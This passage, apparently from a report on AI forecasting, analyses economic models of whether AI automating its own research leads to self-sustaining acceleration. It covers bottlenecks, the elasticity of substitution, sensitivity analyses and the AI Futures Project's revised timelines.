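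Both percentages are rough. The threshold depends on r, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research inputs still triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the estimated 9%. The threshold also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally. Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale give some reason to doubt this.

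The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff may overstate their uplift, and the survey covered Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points extend to Opus 4.8. More importantly, a fourfold uplift in labour raises research effort by less than fourfold. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 on labour, the 9% becomes 5%, and with an exponent of one third it becomes 3%.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the current response would be 17% per point, above the original threshold. A pattern like this is quite plausible, since a model that can't finish a research task adds little until it can. Anthropic's surveys also suggest a recent increase. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, during which the index would normally rise by about eight points. That is 14% per point,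 or 5% to 8% after allowing for labour's share of research effort. Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend, so the index probably rose by more than eight points, which would make the response per point lower.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response from company accounts. Older studies imply that one extra index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company divides its budget well, the rise in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For research effort to rise by 15%, this share would have to be at least half at the top of the range, and at the bottom no share below 100% would be enough. This calculation leaves out tasks that AI couldn't do before, so it probably understates the effect of a better model. But it suggests that making AI better at its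 existing tasks won't be enough by itself.

### Two conditions under partial automation

The distinction between old and new tasks is central to Tadepalli's model. As A rises, the same chips supply more AI labour, and AI can do a larger share of the tasks. Tadepalli asks whether each of these effects grows fast enough to sustain an acceleration when σ is below 1 and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

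The example laboratory from earlier, with 100 people, AI labour equal to 1,900 researchers and σ at 0.5, shows why continued acceleration needs both more AI labour and more tasks that AI can do. Research effort can't exceed 400 while AI does only half of the tasks, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI learns the other tasks but the amount of AI labour stays the same, the limit is 2,000. With either limit, research effort eventually fails to keep up as new ideas get harder to find.

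Slow improvement isn't enough either. People may keep a shrinking share of the tasks, but if it shrinks too slowly, the ceiling on research effort rises more slowly than the difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as

r_E = g_E / g_R > 1

r_C = g_H / [(1−σ) · g_R] > 1

where g_E is the growth rate of AI labour per chip, g_H is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The factor 1−σ appears because a given fall in the human share raises the ceiling by less when bottlenecks are stronger.

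**Efficiency.** The point estimate for r_E is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI labour about 2.1 times as plentiful, barely more than the doubling needed for research to keep accelerating. Half the weight in this estimate is on the price of running open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, which on its own would put r_E at about 1.4. The other half is on three estimates of training efficiency. One of these counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it would put r_E at about 0.1 if it applied to AI labour.

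**Automated share.** The point estimate for r_C is 3.45, which means that each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling on research effort 11-fold. According to Tadepalli's conversion, software improvements lengthen time horizons fast enough to cut the human share of tasks by more than two thirds every year. With σ at 0.61, this raises the ceiling about 20-fold a year.

On these numbers, the condition on the supply of AI labour is closer to failing. A cut of about 6% in r_E would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast AI learned new tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions hold about half of the time.

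The estimate for the automated share is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests, because it relies on time horizons. In Anthropic's own inventory, the share of work that people led fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. If software accounts for 46% of that change, as Tadepalli assumes for time horizons, r_C is only 0.8, much lower than the estimate above. One company's first six months of measured automation are a poor guide to the long run, and the human share may fall faster later. Still, it is too early to treat this condition as safely met.

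### Acceleration in easily checked skills

Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in AI research that would have little effect on the wider economy. They distinguish *narrow* capability, the skills that feed back into AI research, from *broad* capability, the skills that produce economic value. AI can keep improving its own algorithms through narrow capability alone, because this requires finding changes that make training more efficient, not running a hospital or judging a legal argument.

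Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much it continues to gain from better algorithms (a higher A). Suppose the feedback within AI research has a total strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration. Broad capability then accelerates only if its response to A falls by less than 0.2% for each 1% rise in A. That response could easily fall faster if broad skills need data that companies are slow to collect, such as records of how good managers make decisions.

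In a narrow acceleration, mathematics and software would probably keep advancing quickly, since a computer can check much of the work. But the acceleration might spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

The loop could also stall within AI research. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half of the computing power for training, making one 1,000 times as efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Early in that improvement, progress might look self-sustaining. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect *growth spurts*, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test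 and then slows down until it can improve the rest.

### Revenue and investment

So far, we have assumed a fixed number of chips, but better AI earns money and attracts investors, and the company buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two economic routes to the loop: income can pay for training compute, which raises capability directly, or for chips that run experiments and AI researchers. In their formula, the strengths of all the routes add up, so several weak routes can together produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

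They don't put numbers on this version, but a rough calculation is possible. Each year, AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling and the index has been rising by about 14 points. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8%. Suppose also that investment rises in proportion to revenue and that chips make up two thirds of research spending.

| Route | Strength, generous assumptions | Strength, cautious assumptions |
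|---|---|---|
| Better AI adds to research effort | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Revenue buys chips for research | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.41 | 0.61 |

The cautious column gives labour an exponent of one third and attributes only half of revenue growth to better models. The total could be above or below 1, so including revenue might make a company's acceleration self-sustaining even though its research loop is too weak alone. The calculation ignores delays, which matter a great deal. An AI system can try out new code today, while a data centre takes years to build. Investors also fund much of the spending at present, so budgets depend on what they expect as well as on what customers pay.

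In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study the same kind of loop for a whole economy. Their model includes several research sectors that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more AI. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. So little automation outside software is enough because each loop offsets part of the diminishing returns in the others.

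The wider economy may respond more slowly than the simulation implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In their review of the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

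### Where the models disagree

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that the loop is too weak to keep research accelerating, while Tadepalli's point estimates suggest that it is just strong enough. The two results are compatible, because the calibration measures the loop's recent strength and Tadepalli's conditions describe where it leads if present trends continue. In the example laboratory with half of its tasks automated, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by only 0.05%. Even if that laboratory met both of Tadepalli's conditions, its progress could still slow until AI had taken over more of the work.

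Researchers disagree about the value of extra AI labour. Tadepalli thinks its supply is the likely limit on an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop in which cheaper AI labour speeds up research is currently weak, because agents in METR's tests stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Those agents worked alone and could probably reach only the easier discoveries. If so, the tests show that extra labour from the models of mid-2026 added little, but extra labour from a model that could do more of the work might add more.

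Researchers also dispute whether λ is constant, as nearly all these models assume. If it is, a large enough team can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements in sequence. Training runs also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid duplicating one another's work.

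Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much effort a laboratory can use at once. Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, raise this ceiling over time. If it rises as fast as research effort, the usual condition for an explosion, r above 1, still applies. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than A, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may increase the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely, even if r is above 1. In all three cases, an r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs.

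Automated researchers can share code and results instantly, and they won't leave to start a competitor. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large but limited increase in how many researchers can work together. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having many of them.

Davidson and colleagues are generally more optimistic about bottlenecks, and find that they don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That result concerns tasks AI can't yet do, so it doesn't address Trammell's point about tasks that take time. Trammell proposes testing this point directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the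 ceiling on progress rises.

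## How predictions change with the assumptions

Forecasters disagree about nearly every number in these models, but some of the disagreements hardly affect the results. To find those that matter, one can change a single number in Jones's formula, hold the others fixed and see how much the result changes.

### One assumption at a time

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the research tasks that people now do. As in the main worked case, machines start with half of all tasks (a = 1/2) and a third of the budget (s = 1/3). The table shows how many times faster research becomes, depending on σ and on how much more productive machines get.

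| σ | Used by | Productivity unchanged | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | AI Futures Model, for coding | 1.6 | 7.4 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.5 | Jones | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 0.61 | *GATE* and Tadepalli | 2.2 | 12 | 42 | 175 |
| 2/3 | Davidson | 2.5 | 14 | 55 | 422 |

If machines become 10 times as productive, raising σ from 1/3 to 0.61 makes the speed-up 1.6 times as large. If their productivity is unlimited, the same change makes the speed-up more than 8 times as large.

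The difference arises because σ matters more when the inputs are more lopsided. The tasks left to people originally took up 2/15 of the budget. If everything else becomes free, the laboratory can put 7.5 times as much into them, and at σ = 0 research becomes exactly 7.5 times as fast. With a higher σ, the laboratory can also use its enormous supply of machine work to replace some of the scarce human work. With only a tenfold gain in productivity, the supply of machine work is much smaller, so how well it can replace human work matters less.

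The table keeps s and a fixed, so each row implies a different starting point. For machines to do half of the tasks with a third of the money, they must already be 2.8 times as cost-effective as people if σ is 1/3, 4 times if it is 0.5 and 5.9 times if it is 0.61. If machines were instead 4 times as cost-effective in every row and s were recalculated, the speed-up with unlimited productivity would go from 18 to 201 as σ rises from 1/3 to 0.61, a slightly wider range than the 21 to 175 in the table.

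The next table keeps σ at 0.5 and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | AI 10 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | | 9.6 | 56 |
| Human tasks that AI takes over | 60% | 5.3 | 14 |
| | 95% | 18 | 900 |
| Machine cost share today (s) | 10% | 18 | 31 |
| | 45% | 7.5 | 83 |
| Automated share today (a) | 40% | 7.5 | 56 |
| | 70% | 13 | 56 |

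The cost share has opposite effects in the two columns. If machines do half of the tasks for only 10% of the budget, they must already be excellent value, so giving them more tasks helps a lot even if they improve only tenfold. But a laboratory that spends so little on machines saves little when they become free. The two effects cancel when machines become 81 times as productive, which makes research 25 times as fast whatever the cost share is.

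The share of tasks automated today does not affect the limit, because only the cost of the remaining human tasks matters once machines are free. This is useful because that share is not well known.

Whether σ matters more than the number of tasks AI takes over depends on which values of σ one considers plausible. Over the range in the first table, σ matters less. But Tadepalli allows any value from 0 to 0.83, and over that range the speed-up rises from 5 to 38 with a tenfold productivity gain, and from 7.5 to about 140,000 with an unlimited gain. A forecast for very productive AI that relies on a single value of σ is therefore close to meaningless.

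### Changing all the assumptions together

Several inputs are usually uncertain at once, and their effects combine. Tadepalli's model has six such inputs, and Tadepalli drew random values for all of them 200,000 times, each from a range based on published evidence. Tadepalli checked whether each draw met the two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration: AI labour has to become plentiful fast enough, and the human share of tasks has to shrink fast enough.

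| Condition met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Only the shrinking human share | 37% |
| Only the supply of AI labour | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of input combinations that produce a self-sustaining acceleration, not the probability of one, and it would change with different input ranges. The data are also patchy. For example, the estimate of growth in research staff covers the period since late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency progress covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The simulation also omits anything missing from the model, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, which would make a lasting acceleration less likely, or superhuman research taste, which would make it more likely.

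The simulation is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. Overall, 49% of random draws lead to a lasting acceleration. Among the fifth of draws in which AI becomes more efficient most slowly, none do. Among the fifth in which it does so fastest, 85% do. Knowing this rate reduces the variance of the yes-or-no outcome by 45%, averaged over all possible rates.

By the same measure, knowing how fast research staff grow removes 11% of the uncertainty. Knowing σ removes 2%, and so does knowing how quickly long tasks become rare. Knowing all five inputs other than efficiency progress removes only 24%. Removing the remaining 31% requires knowing efficiency progress together with some of the other inputs. For instance, a moderate rate of efficiency progress is enough if research staff grew slowly over the same period, but not if they grew quickly.

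### Why σ affects the size of a speed-up more than its persistence

σ can change a speed-up from 21-fold to 175-fold, but it accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating. This is because σ appears in only one of Tadepalli's two conditions, and the other one usually determines the outcome.

The condition on the human share requires a value above 1, and in the central case the value is 3.45. Lowering σ from 0.61 to 0, the strongest possible bottleneck, reduces this value only to about 1.35. The value for the condition on AI labour stays at 1.07 because it doesn't depend on σ. Both conditions therefore hold for every σ in the range when the other inputs are at their central values.

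If AI takes over tasks quickly enough, human work eventually stops being the main constraint, and research effort grows as fast as the supply of AI labour. Stronger bottlenecks lower research effort but don't change its eventual growth rate. Suppose two laboratories have reached this stage, and each doubling of research effort produces only 0.8 of a doubling in AI labour. One laboratory is 175 times as fast as before AI and the other 21 times. The faster one makes its next improvement in about an eighth of the time, but in both laboratories each doubling of AI labour takes 19% longer than the one before.

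All this depends on Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI takes over tasks, which is based on time horizons. Anthropic's inventory implied much slower automation, enough to put the condition on the human share at about 0.8. At that speed, the condition holds only if σ is above roughly 0.69, and σ becomes one of the most important inputs. The 2% therefore depends on this model and these ranges, and is a poor reason to stop trying to measure σ.

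### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

Besides simulating how much a forecast would change with different inputs, we can look at how much the forecasts of one group, the AI Futures Project, changed as evidence came in.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described AI taking over its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s.

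| Revision | Main change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model, with ideas getting harder to find and a limited supply of experiment compute | Model's date for full coding automation up to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Coding automation about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue added to time horizons | Slightly earlier |
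| November 2026 | METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic | AI that replaces researchers now likely in 2027 |

**December 2025.** Most of this delay came from changes to the equations. Lifland's own median for coding automation moved from 2030 to 2032, a much smaller change than the model's, because Lifland had already added time for possible mistakes in the earlier model.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6.

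A simple extrapolation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes affects the predicted date. A five-hour horizon must double about ten times to reach three years of human work. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half, a change based on measurements, brings the date forward by 15 months. Lowering the target from three years to one, which is a matter of judgement, brings it forward another 6 months.

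In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting method considerably, but their predicted dates changed very little. They said this made them somewhat more confident, but three months later that confidence looked misplaced.

By November 2026, METR's estimate implied that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which had been very unlikely even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029, and the others had expected it later. Now Lifland and colleagues all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

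These revisions don't all concern the same milestone, so one can't add them up. An AI has to do more to replace researchers than to replace programmers, so the November revision is larger than it looks from the dates.

The group also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, and the result depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Giving every prediction equal weight, instead of averaging within categories first, would have raised this to 75%. Measured by METR's figure for the speed-up in AI research, however, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario in November. Naam found the scenario far too optimistic about the length of tasks that AI completes. The scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as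 those measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain formulas

Forecasters can be wrong about a parameter, such as how long a time horizon takes to double, or about the form of the model, such as whether experiment compute needs its own term. Simulations that vary the parameter values account only for the first kind of error. Drawing a thousand values of β does not correct a formula that leaves out experiment compute.

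In the AI Futures Project's models, errors in the form of the model have mattered at least as much as errors in parameter values. The April 2025 model assumed there were no diminishing returns, and sampling from its parameter ranges could not have revealed the mistake. Forecasters can allow for such errors only by judgement. In August 2026, for example, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly because of unknown problems with the model.

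It is hard to know which way to make such an adjustment. In 2025 Lifland was right to expect a later date than the model gave. In December 2025 Lifland again moved the date later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, which was probably a mistake judging by the evidence as of November 2026. Widening the range in both directions would have been safer than moving its centre.

The November forecast raises the same problem. The forecasters updated their model by keeping its formulas and discarding the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for AI that replaces researchers is February 2027. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so those that remain have unusual parameters. Relying on them makes sense if the August parameters were wrong, but is much riskier if the formulas were, because a simulation can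 then match one observation by accident and still give a bad forecast. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They considered several explanations for the original error but reached no firm conclusion.

Simpler methods avoid this problem but give a range of answers. A linear extrapolation of research taste puts the same milestone in July or September 2027, and an exponential extrapolation of staff-reported uplift puts it in mid-2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. These forecasters have much the same evidence, so most of the difference comes from the curve they fit to it.

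METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would have made progress 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast. Under the August model, the low end would have been much less surprising.

### What the same evidence implies about lasting acceleration

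Evidence can bring a forecast date much closer without saying much about what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson considers each step in the feedback loop separately:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger, since a moderate rise in capability led to a large rise in AI's contribution.
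- **From more labour to more research effort.** A roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest bottlenecks, but experiments could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, which would slow progress if computing power stopped growing.
- **From more research effort to better AI.** Some of the recent progress came from fresh opportunities such as reinforcement learning. Each unit of effort may therefore have achieved a little more than expected.

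If extra AI labour alone raised research effort 1.7-fold, that would limit how severe a bottleneck experiments could be. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiments would have to be above about 0.43 if the two start out equally important, or above 0.57 if experiments have two thirds of the weight. At any lower σ, no amount of added labour could raise research effort 1.7-fold. This excludes a σ near zero but is consistent with the range that Davidson favours, 0.83 to 1.

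Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the premise that labour caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that growth in experiment compute probably drove some of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in *training* compute explained little of it, but experiment compute is a different input. If growth in experiment compute accounted for half of METR's extra 0.9, AI would have made progress at most 1.45 times as fast, and the lower limits on σ would fall.

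Tadepalli also objects to the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. People who expect this step to take a long time often think the obstacle will be collecting data from other fields, and METR's estimate is no reason for them to change their minds because METR studied only AI research. This is a good objection to the forecast that AI will probably outperform experts at everything soon, but it doesn't affect the forecast for AI research.

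### Which measurement would help most

Tadepalli's variance shares suggest measuring how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The simulation probably understates the uncertainty in this rate, because it draws from a single distribution centred on an average of four estimates. The lowest estimate, about 9% a year, is so far from the centre that it is almost never drawn. If that estimate is right for AI labour, the acceleration can't last.

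A reasonably precise estimate of how fast better software alone lowers the cost of AI labour could settle one of the two conditions. If the cost falls by a factor of more than about 3.2 each year, the condition on AI labour holds for every rate of research growth in Tadepalli's range. If the factor is below about 1.9, the condition fails for every rate in that range. Between these values, forecasters would also need a better estimate of research growth. The open-model prices that Tadepalli weights most heavily give a factor of 3.2, which is right at the upper threshold.

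AI companies could measure the rate directly by giving each new model the same set of real research tasks and recording how much computing power it uses per successful result, counting the power used in failed attempts. Holding the hardware constant would separate the effect of better software from that of better chips. The same records would show which tasks each model can do for the first time, and therefore how quickly the automated share is rising. The results would provide evidence about both of Tadepalli's conditions, and repeating the test every few months would help explain why time horizons and Anthropic's inventory imply such different rates of automation.

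A better efficiency estimate would not settle how far experiments hold back research. To find out, a company would have to vary AI labour and experiment compute separately, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Such a trial would reduce uncertainty about the form of the models, which a better efficiency estimate cannot do. For forecasts of the next year or two, the trial may be more valuable than a better estimate, because the dispute over METR's estimate is largely about which of these inputs caused the acceleration.
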